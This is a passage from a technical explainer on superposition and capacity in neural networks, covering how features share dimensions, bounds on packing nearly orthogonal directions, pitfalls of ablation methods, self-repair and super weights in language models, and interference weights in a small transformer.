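Scherlis and colleagues treat training as dividing a fixed total of m dimensions among features. The marginal value of capacity for a feature is how much the loss falls when the feature gets slightly more. At the best division, every feature that shares dimensions has the same marginal value, λ, because otherwise moving capacity from a feature with a lower value to one with a higher value would reduce the loss. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal value is still above λ when its capacity reaches 1, and nothing if the value is below λ even at zero capacity.

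This rule assumes only that more capacity never hurts and that some matrix achieves each division of it. The rule leads features to share a dimension only when returns diminish, meaning that each extra bit of capacity helps a feature less than the one before. If returns increase, giving one feature a whole dimension and dropping the other works better than splitting the dimension between them.

Giving a sparse feature more capacity tends to have diminishing returns. Scherlis and colleagues calculated this exactly for a network with squared activations that must output Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The result depends on the features' kurtosis k, which is their average fourth power divided by their squared variance. Kurtosis is high for a quantity that is usually zero. A feature gets a whole dimension if vᵢ is above a threshold λ, gets nothing if vᵢ is below 2λ/(k − 1),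 and shares dimensions with other features if vᵢ is in between. If k is 3 or less, no feature shares.

For a feature that is active with probability p, always has the same size when active, and has a random sign, k is 1/p. Such features can share dimensions only if p is below ⅓. At p = 0.1, they can share dimensions even if their importance differs by a factor of up to 4.5. At p = 0.001, that limit is about 500.

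The formula also shows how important a new feature must be to receive any capacity. Suppose 10,000 equally important features share 1,000 dimensions, and each is active on one input in a thousand. An equally rare new feature receives some capacity if it is more than about 2% as important as each existing feature. The threshold is low because each existing feature has only a tenth of a dimension, and taking some of that away does very little harm.

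The exact thresholds don't carry over to other networks. In the squared-activation model, capacity changes smoothly with importance, whereas in the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues it often stays at ½, because features form opposite pairs. Changes in the ReLU model can also be abrupt. Elhage and colleagues stored five sparse features in two dimensions as a pentagon, then varied how often one of them was active. As that feature became more frequent, the other four directions moved away from it. When it was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the rare feature disappeared. Training can also make features share neurons even when the network is wide enough to give each its own (see "Whether superposition shows that a network is full").

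### The price of one more feature

If all d directions have length 1, their total squared overlap has a simple lower bound:

Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ d(d − m)/m.

The bound follows from the d × d matrix WᵀW, which contains all the dot products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to d. At most m of them are non-zero, because the directions lie in m dimensions. The sum of their squares is smallest when m of them equal d/m, which gives d²/m. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the matrix. Subtracting d for the diagonal entries leaves at least d(d − m)/m for the rest. The pentagon reaches this bound, at 5 × 3/2 = 7.5.

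Adding one feature raises the bound by

[(d + 1)(d + 1 − m) − d(d − m)]/m = (2d + 1 − m)/m.

The least possible total overlap is zero for up to m features. The first feature beyond m adds about 1, a feature added at d = 2m adds about 3, and one added at d = 10m adds about 19. The overlap each new feature adds therefore rises steadily, and there is no number of features beyond m at which the space becomes full.

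These figures assume that all the directions shift to the best new arrangement. If the existing directions were already in the best arrangement and stayed there, a new one would add 2d/m, or about 1 more. The figures also assume equal lengths and don't account for which features occur together. Two features that are never active on the same input can point in opposite directions without interfering. Features that are often active together interfere much more than the average.

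The overlap between two features causes an error only when at least one of them is active, so sparsity reduces how often the network pays this price. Take m = 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features with random directions of unit length. Each feature is active with probability 0.001 and then has size 1 and a random sign, so about ten are active at a time. The squared overlap of two random directions averages 1/m. The noise in one feature's reading therefore has a variance of about

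dp/m = 10,000 × 0.001/1,000 = 0.010.

Going from 10,000 to 11,000 features raises the variance of the noise from 0.010 to 0.011. Its standard deviation rises from 0.100 to 0.105, compared with a signal of size 1. Arranging the 10,000 directions as well as possible instead of at random would lower the variance only from 0.010 to 0.009.

If a decoder uses the readings as they are, even this small increase outweighs the benefit of adding features. Each additional feature adds about 0.02 to the squared error summed over all the readings, whereas leaving it out would add only 0.001, because it is so rarely active. Adding features does help if the decoder ignores small readings. Suppose it counts a feature as active only when the reading is larger than 0.6 in absolute value, and then outputs 1 or −1. If the noise is roughly normal for a given number of active features, the decoder misreads about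 5 features per thousand inputs when there are 10,000 features, and about 12 when there are 11,000. Without the extra 1,000 features, it would miss about 1,000 activations over the same inputs.

So a 10% increase in noise variance more than doubles the number of misreadings, but adding the features still prevents far more errors than it causes. The layer has room for all of them "without harm" if 20 misreadings per thousand inputs are acceptable, but not if the limit is 6.

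*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found a similar pattern in trained toy models. When almost all features were in superposition, the loss was roughly proportional to the average number of active features, and inversely proportional to m unless a few features were much more frequent than the rest. The noise variance dp/m scales in the same way, since dp is the average number of active features.

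Liu and colleagues also looked at four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The last matrix of such a model has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, and vocabularies of over 50,000 tokens have to fit into at most a few thousand dimensions. Treating tokens as features, they found that the mean squared overlap between directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. This suggests that 1/m is a reasonable estimate of the overlap in real models, at least for this matrix. It doesn't show that training arranged the directions carefully, because random directions would give the same result.

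### Why so many directions fit

An m-dimensional space has room for only m directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with m. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a standard proof using random directions. The proof sets each coordinate of each direction to 1/√m or −1/√m by a coin flip. The dot product of two directions is then an average of m random signs, which is very likely to be close to zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far such averages stray from zero, the absolute value of the dot product exceeds μ with probability at most 2exp(−mμ²/2).

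There are fewer than d²/2 pairs. The probability that any pair overlaps by more than μ is therefore below d²exp(−mμ²/2). If this is less than 1, at least one set of coin flips produces no such pair. A set of d directions with no overlap above μ therefore exists whenever

d ≤ exp(mμ²/4).

With 1,000 dimensions and a limit of 0.2, this guarantees about 22,000 directions. Raising the limit to 0.3 guarantees nearly six billion. Doubling the dimensions while keeping the limit at 0.2 squares the original 22,000, to about 485 million.

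Choosing directions carefully can't improve much on choosing them at random. Garg and colleagues cite a 2003 theorem by Noga Alon, which implies that d directions with overlaps below μ need a width of at least the order of log d/(μ² log(1/μ)). Random directions need a width of the order of log d/μ², which is within a factor of log(1/μ) of the best possible.

The forum post *how much superposition is there* measures how much random directions overlap in spaces as wide as those of real models. It takes the largest overlap that each direction has with any other and averages this over all directions. For 16,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2, the average is 0.14. By this measure, ten trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions overlap less than 100,000 random directions in 768 dimensions. Ten trillion features would be roughly one for every token that a large language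 model sees in training, so the number of available directions is unlikely to limit such a model.

### Reading many features at once

A decoder may fail to read a sum of many features even when each pair overlaps only slightly. If k features are active and each overlaps feature i by μ, the interference can reach kμ when all the contributions have the same sign. To keep this below a tolerance ε in every case, μ must be at most ε/k. Putting this into the packing result gives a sufficient width of about 4k² log d/ε², which grows with the square of k but only logarithmically with d, the number of possible features.

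For 10,000 features, ten of them active, and a tolerance of ½, this formula requires about 14,700 dimensions, more than the 10,000 needed to give every feature its own. For a billion features, it requires about 33,000. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the possible features vastly outnumber the active ones. In the earlier example, 1,000 dimensions were enough for 10,000 features with few misreadings, because interference with random signs mostly cancels and grows only with the square root of k. The guarantee needs more dimensions because it also covers the rare inputs on which none of the interference cancels.

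Choosing better directions can't avoid the roughly quadratic growth in width. Garg and colleagues proved that any linear readout that works for every combination of k active features needs a width at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(d/k). Their proof allows the decoder to read a feature along a different direction from the one that represents it, as in the 45° example. It uses a table of how strongly each reading responds to each feature. The table's diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most the width m. Alon's theorem implies that if m is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair with substantial interference. Some reading must then receive substantial interference from at least 2k features, at least k of them with the same sign. Activating those k together pushes the error past the tolerance.

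For features that are either on or off, the same bound applies to a decoder that adds a bias and a ReLU to each reading, because neither changes which of two readings is larger. The ReLU code for two features in one dimension is consistent with this because it works only when at most one feature is active.

Sparse decoding avoids the squared dependence on k by estimating all the features together. One method, basis pursuit, finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce exactly the observed h. With suitable directions, including random ones, it recovers every combination of k active features exactly from a width of the order of k log(d/k). Doubling the number of active features then requires about twice the width, whereas a linear readout requires nearly four times the width.

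Keeping the directions well separated isn't enough to make the features recoverable. Shi and colleagues point out that with the three directions at 120°, the contributions of three equally active features cancel, so h is zero, just as when none is active. No decoder can tell these two inputs apart. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) therefore requires, in its definition of a linear representation, that each input activate only a few features and that the matrix of directions be well-behaved enough for their values to be recoverable.

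Basis pursuit also takes far more computation than one layer of a network can do. A single ReLU neuron in the next layer can compute only a linear readout with a bias and a ReLU, so the nearly quadratic bound applies if the neuron has to detect an on-or-off feature reliably in every combination. Garg and colleagues leave open whether several layers together could decode more efficiently. Even with a linear readout, the next layer can read any one of an exponential number of features, but it can take only as many readings as it has neurons. This limit matters in "Whether room to store features is room to compute with them".

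## When a removal counts as harmless

The claim that much of a network can be removed and the claim that little of it is wasted both depend on judging whether a removal causes any loss. An experimenter makes four choices that can each reverse that judgement: what to put in place of the removed part, what else to remove with it, which inputs to test and how to score the outputs.

### What to put in the gap

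When an experimenter ablates a neuron, the next layer still needs a value in place of the neuron's activation. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on another input picked at random.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 9 on half of the inputs and 11 on the other half, and the next layer subtracts 10, so the network outputs −1 or 1. Zero ablation makes the output −10 every time, with an average squared error of 101. Mean ablation makes it 0, with an error of 1. Resampling gives the right output half the time and is wrong by 2 otherwise, so its average squared error is 2. In general, for an activation with mean μ and variance σ² that feeds straight into the output, the average squared error is μ² + σ² for zero ablation, σ² for mean ablation and 2σ² for resampling.

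| Activation h | Network's output | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 11 | h − 10 | 101 | 1 | 2 |
| always 10 | h − 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 2 | \|h − 1\| | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The neuron that is always at 10 carries no information about the input, yet zero ablation makes it look essential because simply deleting it changes what the next layer receives. Mean ablation shows that a constant can replace the neuron, so one can delete it after adding its constant contribution to the next layer's bias.

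Mean ablation can also mislead. In the last row, the output is 1 on every input, so the neuron again makes no difference. But mean ablation sets the neuron to its mean activation, 1, which never occurs on real inputs, and the output drops to 0.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from a removal. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the harm done when the replacement value makes later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or unlike any in training. To minimize spoofing, they use gradient descent to find the constant replacement value that hurts performance least, a method they call optimal ablation.

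They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using a task called indirect object identification, in which the model should complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For the median attention head or feed-forward layer, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. So most of the damage that the usual methods measured was spoofing. A study that uses zero ablation will therefore tend to find fewer removable parts. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that with zero ablation, the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well.

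Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. They pair a true statement with a false one that differs in a single detail. If a neuron's activations on the two have midpoint m and differ by Δ (the partner's activation minus the statement's own), then replacing the activation with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes it and −1 replaces it with the opposite signal. Suppose the neuron in the first row of the table has an activation of 9 on true statements and 11 on false ones. Setting it to zero gives a dose of 10 on a true statement and −10 on a false one. Zero ablation therefore sends a signal for "true" ten times as strong as normal, whatever the statement, instead of removing the signal. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose for a particular pair can be large if the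 two activations hardly differ. The dose depends on the data, and the experimenter usually doesn't know its value.

### Removing parts one at a time or together

A network can also contain a backup that becomes active only when another part fails. Let s be a positive signal. A main neuron outputs a = s, a backup neuron outputs b = ReLU(s − 2a), and the network outputs a + b. Normally the backup's input is −s, so it outputs 0 and the network outputs s. Setting the main neuron to zero makes the backup output s, so the network's output doesn't change. Removing only the backup also leaves the network's output at s, but removing both neurons changes it to 0.

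Each neuron passes the single-removal test, but only one of them can be removed. Local measures don't distinguish the backup from a neuron that does nothing under any circumstances, because small changes to the backup's weights have no effect, so its saliencies and its entries in the behavioural Hessian are zero. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved more generally in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that no score based only on a unit's activation, its derivative and the effect of removing it alone from the intact network can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant unit.

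GPT-2 small has backups of this sort for the task with Mary and John. Three attention heads, called name movers, do much of the copying of the right name to the output. Gong and colleagues measured the model's margin, the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong name. A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities. Removing all three name movers changed a margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each of the eleven heads separately.

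Gong and colleagues find such backups by measuring how much the effect of removing a head grows once the name movers are gone. This score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when they replaced the name movers in this test with three other heads whose removal did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

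How often single removals miss the effect of removing a group varies between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tests models that take both images and text on pictures that conflict with what the model learned in training. It reports that in Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that changed when a group of 21 heads was removed didn't change when any one of those heads was removed alone. In PaliGemma 3B the share was 35.3%, and one head accounted for most of the group's effect. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a search found no strong, compact backup after the connections that carry the distinction between living and non-living things were removed, though the redundancy could still be spread over many connections.

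Testing removals one at a time can also undercount the parts that can be removed. The two neurons with output weights of 5 and −5 each fail the single-removal test, although removing both together is harmless. The number of harmless single removals is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many parts can be removed together.

### Self-repair in language models

After an ablation, later parts of a language model often compensate for some of the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave a model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its outputs on other prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer, and some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. For the middle layers, where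 the effect was strongest, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

This model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, which was one earlier guess at the cause. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which would reward having backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared each head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the right token's logit, with the actual fall in that logit after ablation. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, it could be almost zero on one token and larger than the original effect on another, so that removing the head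 improved the prediction.

Part of it isn't a response by other components at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides its final vector by a factor S proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division magnifies whatever remains. If the factor changes from S to S′ and the head's direct effect changes by ΔD, the right token's logit changes by

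(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔD.

If the logit is 15, the head adds 0.5 and the scaling factor shrinks by only 2%, the logit changes by about 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the rescaling repairs more than half of the damage. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair, but warn that the figure is rough. Zero ablation changes the vector's length most, so it produces the most repair of this kind.

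Ahmad and colleagues offer an explanation for much of the rest. If one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the first lowers the logit by only 0.3x, because the subtraction stops too, without any backup switching on. They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the answer. They varied the strength of their intervention on these neurons in steps and measured how the contributions of 81 later neurons and other directions changed. The contribution of a backup that switches on after a failure should stay flat at first and then rise. Instead, 68 of the 81 contributions changed roughly linearly, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three intervention strengths predicted the contributions at two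 intermediate strengths well.

Deleting a dormant backup changes nothing until something else fails, so one could call it spare capacity. A component that normally opposes another is in use, and deleting it changes the output at once. Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task, but in GPT-2 small, too, all seven heads that followed their rule were of the opposing kind. Rushing and Nanda saw the backup name movers copy names on other text, so even these heads aren't idle in general.

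Layers often oppose each other in this way even in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the running vector. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed what the previous one had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger as training continued. So if deleting a layer does little harm, the reason may be that the next layer would have reversed part of what it added.

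Self-repair also seems to weaken with size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed name-copying heads from six Pythia models until the lost direct effect was 0.5 logits in each. In the model with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network made up for the whole loss. In the model with 12 billion, about 0.38 logits of the loss reached the output. The small model had more suppression that it could reduce to offset the loss. Two heads that lower the predicted name's score took off about 1.1 logits in normal running, compared with 0.2 in the large model. When Gupta and colleagues instead rounded the weights of the name-copying heads to 4 bits, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, though not steadily.

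Larger models usually lose less performance when a given share of their weights is removed, possibly because more of their weights hardly matter. They may still recover less from losing a head that matters. Gupta and colleagues studied only one narrow task, though, and when they pruned heads at random, recovery didn't fall steadily with model size.

### Neurons that never fire

If a neuron outputs 0 on every probe input, zero, mean and resample ablation all leave its output at 0. Removing one such neuron, or a thousand together, therefore doesn't change the network's outputs on the probe set. The only remaining uncertainty is whether inputs outside the probe set activate these neurons.

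Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted "dead" neurons, those that never fired on the test text, in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLUs. The test text contained more than 20 million tokens from encyclopedia articles, code, court opinions, medical abstracts, online discussions and other sources. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the feed-forward neurons were dead. All the layers with many dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and larger models had more dead neurons. *SparseGPT* removed 60% of the weights from OPT-175B, which belongs to the same family, so dead neurons may account for part of that result.

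Voita and colleagues point out that a silent neuron may respond to a pattern too rare to appear in their sample of 20 million tokens. A neuron that fires on one token in 7 million has about a 6% chance of staying silent throughout that sample, if its firings are independent. It would fire about two million times over 15 trillion training tokens, a figure Morris and colleagues give for one model. Rare patterns also tend to cluster, which makes them even easier to miss. A neuron for Portuguese legal terms might fire hundreds of times in one document and never in the next million.

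Nobody seems to have repeated the count on comparable terms. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that over 30% of neurons are dead in models trained with a penalty that pushes activations towards zero, but it counts a neuron as dead if it doesn't fire during one training step of about a million tokens. A neuron that fires on average once in a million tokens would be counted as dead more than a third of the time. *Stochastic activations* (2025) uses the size of a neuron's incoming weights instead, which requires no probe set. In models trained by randomly switching between two activation functions, a large fraction of the neurons had incoming weights less than a thousandth of the average size. Such neurons can hardly respond to any input, which is better evidence that they are unused. Many current models don't use ReLUs. The four that Ahmad and colleagues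 studied have smooth activation functions that are rarely exactly zero, so counting their dead neurons would require a threshold for how close to zero an activation must be.

Which attention heads count as inactive also depends on the measure. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) tested one model on increasingly long texts. By one measure, the number of inactive heads kept falling as the texts got longer. By another, the share of inactive heads fluctuated on short texts and settled on long ones. The inactive heads were also in different places under the two measures.

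### Damage that averages hide

An experimenter who looks only at average accuracy can easily miss failures on rare cases, even if the probe set includes them. Suppose a test has 100 equally common classes and allows a drop of five percentage points in accuracy. A pruned classifier could get every image in five classes wrong and still pass. If a class makes up one image in a thousand, getting all of its images wrong lowers accuracy by at most a tenth of a point.

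Gupta and colleagues review the evidence that this happens. A 2019 study by Hooker and colleagues found that compression harmed rare examples disproportionately. Later studies of language models found particular losses on questions that need stored knowledge, on long texts and in languages with little training data. Some of these studies concern quantisation rather than pruning, but the same point about scoring applies. Jaiswal and colleagues showed in 2024 that perplexity can miss failures on knowledge questions. In a 2026 experiment by Duan, coarser rounding of Gemma-2-2B's weights or activations slightly improved its perplexity but degraded 18.7% of the active features that a separate network had identified in the model.

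Accuracy can also stay level while the answers change. Suppose that after pruning, a model gets 5% of all questions wrong that it used to get right, and another 5% right that it used to get wrong. Its score is the same, but a tenth of its answers have changed in correctness. In 2024, Dutta and colleagues found changes in both directions among models with similar scores. Such changes may be harmless to someone who only needs the score, but they are a clear sign that the deleted weights did something.

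### A single weight that a model can't do without

Removing a single weight can ruin a model. Researchers at Apple found that Llama-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, can't produce meaningful text without one particular weight, which they call a super weight. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, did only slight damage.

The super weight sits in an early layer, in the matrix that maps the feed-forward neurons' activations back to the running vector. It multiplies a large activation, which creates an enormous value in one coordinate of that vector. The later layers only add to the vector, so the value persists. The super weight lowers the output probability of very common words such as "the". Removing it makes those words far more likely and the words that carry the meaning far less likely.

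Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal in five models, using the positions the original study published. Each tested model has one to six super weights.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Easy science questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6%, 27.0% |
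| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3%, 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9%, 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3%, 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8%, 25.1% |

OLMo-7B shows again how much the choice of test matters. It can no longer predict text, but it still picks the right answer out of four 60% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

In five more models, Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest weights and saw no effect. They take this as a sign that not every language model has super weights. But the original method finds super weights by spikes in the activations, not by weight size, so the result mainly shows that size is a poor guide to where super weights are.

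The average effect of removing a weight would not reveal a super weight. In OLMo-1B, the two removals raise the loss by about 8.2 per token, which is only about six billionths per weight when divided among the model's 1.28 billion weights. Someone who removed a thousand random weights one at a time would almost certainly miss both and might conclude that no single weight matters. A few weights can be indispensable even when a typical weight has almost no effect, and a pruning method has to find those few before it can safely remove the rest.

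A super weight's importance is also a poor guide to how much information it holds. According to Apple, the enormous activation has the same size and position whatever the prompt. As with the neuron stuck at 10, setting it to zero is disastrous, but a constant in the right place should replace most of its function. Damage under zero ablation is therefore a bad measure of how much of a network's capacity a part uses.

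### What to state with an ablation result

A claim that removing part of a network did no harm means little without five facts: which inputs were tested, how much change was tolerated, what value replaced the removed part, whether parts were removed one at a time or together, and how much retraining followed. Four results from this literature differ on nearly all of these.

| Result | Inputs | Change in performance | Replacement | Removed | Retraining |
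|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues: 89% of AlexNet's weights | photographs | none in top-five accuracy | zero | together, in rounds | 173 hours |
| *SparseGPT*: 60% of OPT-175B's weights | general text | negligible rise in perplexity | zero, other weights adjusted | together | none |
| Voita and colleagues: dead neurons in OPT-66B | 20 million tokens of mixed text | none in any output | makes no difference | together | none |
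| Gong and colleagues: three name movers in GPT-2 small | sentences with two names | 0.28 of a margin of 2.57 | zero | three together, backups kept | none |

The tolerance needs the most care. An experimenter should report the average, the share of individual outputs that changed, and the result for the worst-affected group of inputs. If the removal is meant to show that a part was unused, the experimenter should compare the altered network's outputs with the original's, rather than compare their scores.

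## Whether connections with no effect are spare room

The ablations in the previous section removed neurons, heads, layers or weights, all of which exist as numbers in the network. A connection between two features has to be calculated, because features are directions in a shared space and no single parameter links them. Researchers multiply out the matrices between two interpretable units to get a virtual weight, which is the direct linear effect of one unit on the other. Many virtual weights have almost no effect on a network's outputs. They might be spare capacity that the network could use for something else, or they might be a by-product of features sharing dimensions, in which case deleting them would free no capacity.

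### How shared dimensions create connections

In the earlier example, two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. The network multiplies feature 1 by w₁ = 1 and feature 2 by w₂ = −1, then adds the products. To recover the features, it multiplies the sum by each weight again and applies a ReLU. Multiplying out the two steps gives four virtual weights.

| | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 |
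|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Feature 2 | −1 | 1 |

Only the two weights of 1 are necessary for the task. The two weights of −1 exist because the features share a dimension. Suppose each feature can take any value from 0 to 1 and the two are never active together. When one feature is active, a weight of −1 makes the other feature's reading negative, and the ReLU turns it into 0. The reading would also be 0 if that weight were deleted. The two weights of −1, half of the virtual weights, therefore have no effect on any output.

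Yet this network has no spare capacity of any kind. It has only two parameters, and deleting either one loses a feature. It has no flat direction, because the readings are w₁²f₁ and w₂²f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the features' values, so changing either parameter changes a reading. A third feature would have to point the same way as one of the first two, and the readings wouldn't show which of the two was present. Deleting an unwanted connection from the actual network would also lose a feature, because each unwanted connection is the product w₁w₂, which is zero only if one of the parameters is zero.

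Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied the same effect with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They used the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses features with a matrix W and reads them back with Wᵀ, and examined WᵀW, the table of virtual weights between features. If each feature affected only its own reading, WᵀW would be the identity matrix, which has rank 100 for 100 features. WᵀW has rank 20 at most because it passes through 20 dimensions, so a network that stores all 100 features must have some nonzero unwanted weights. If every feature is stored at length 1, the squares of the 9,900 unwanted weights add up to at least 400. A typical unwanted weight is therefore at least about 0.2 in size, compared with 1 for a wanted one.

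Olah and colleagues trained the model twice from different random starts. The wanted weights were clearly positive both times, but the unwanted weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. The unwanted weights seem to reflect how each network happened to arrange its directions rather than anything about the task.

An interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the network's behaviour and exists because features share dimensions. Size alone isn't enough to identify these weights. In a harder toy model, the network passes 128 features through 16 dimensions and has to approximate a random pattern of connections instead of the identity. Wanted and unwanted weights overlapped in size in this model, at least before training had converged. Olah and colleagues describe all these results as preliminary and have low confidence in them.

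### A small transformer with 331 million connections

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference weights in a transformer trained on text. It has one layer, a running vector of 256 dimensions, four attention heads, 1,024 feed-forward neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, for a total of 2.9 million parameters. It omits the usual rescaling of the running vector, so each path through the network is a fixed product of matrices.

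A single feed-forward neuron often responds to several features. Turner, Wu and Batson therefore replaced the neurons with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to reproduce the original layer's output using features that are mostly inactive. The transcoder has 4,096 features, and a correction term supplies whatever it misses. They then multiplied out every path from an input through a feature to an output token. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 possible token positions.

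| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to output token | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature to output token | 16.8 million |
| Input to output token, through each attention head | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature, through each attention head | 83.9 million |
| Input to input, setting how strongly each head attends | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, over 100 times the number of parameters.

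They scored these weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions. Let a be the list of amounts that the weight adds to the tokens' logits on some input, and p the list of the tokens' probabilities. The effectiveness is

½ E[Var_p(a)],

where Var_p(a) is the variance of the added amounts, with each token weighted by its probability, and E is the average over a large body of text. This approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the predictions with and without the weight. For a virtual weight w that feeds a single output token, it becomes ½w²E[s²p(1 − p)], where s is the activation of the unit at the other end and p is that token's probability.

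A large weight can therefore have almost no effect. If a connection adds 2 to the logit of a token whose probability is one in a million, it contributes 0.000002 to the average. A connection that adds 0.2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.2 contributes 0.0032, 1,600 times as much.

A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one deletes it. It is positive if the weight improves the predictions and negative if it makes them worse. For a weight that adds an amount a to one token's logit, the change in loss on a given input is

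log(1 − p(1 − e⁻ᵃ)) + a·c,

where c is 1 if that token is the correct one and 0 otherwise. Both scores are in nats, the unit of the loss when one uses natural logarithms.

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to an output token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. For this pair, c is always 0 and the logarithm is negative for any positive a, so any effect the connection has is harmful.

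The connection does little harm because other paths keep the probability of "utions" low. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN", so there was little pressure during training to remove it. When Turner, Wu and Batson sorted the connections from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, plausible endings in capitals ranked highest, with "T" first and "E" second.

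Other large virtual weights are useful, such as the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text, which go to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But the largest weights of a feature for the ends of French words go to tokens in Arabic script, and those are ineffective and harmful.

### How many connections can go

Turner, Wu and Batson deleted virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text held out of training.

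| Share deleted | Virtual weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

A rise of 0.011 nats in loss increases perplexity by about 1%, and a rise of 0.070 nats increases it by about 7%. Deleting 99% of the virtual weights, which leaves roughly as many as the transformer has parameters, badly damaged the model.

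Very few of the deleted connections had no effect at all. Over 537 million tokens, only about 5% of the virtual weights had an effectiveness of exactly zero. For the connections from "IN", effectiveness ranged over ten orders of magnitude, with no gap between effective and ineffective weights. The share that can be removed therefore depends on the chosen tolerance, as it does for real weights.

Effectiveness also scores connections one at a time, so connections that cancel each other can look important. One feature responds to line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive virtual weights come from positions in the text. Position also affects this feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. Each contribution looks important alone, like the neurons with output weights of 5 and −5, but a constant could replace both.

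Measuring helpfulness for every weight would have taken too much computation, so Turner, Wu and Batson estimated it for a random sample of 7,765, using a billion tokens. In this sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive mean helpfulness and 12.7% were dead. The other 40% or so did harm on average, mostly very little. The helpful weights' total effect was about 13 times that of the harmful ones. In a separate sample that included more of the highly effective weights, the most effective ones were all helpful.

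### Why 70% removable doesn't mean 70% free

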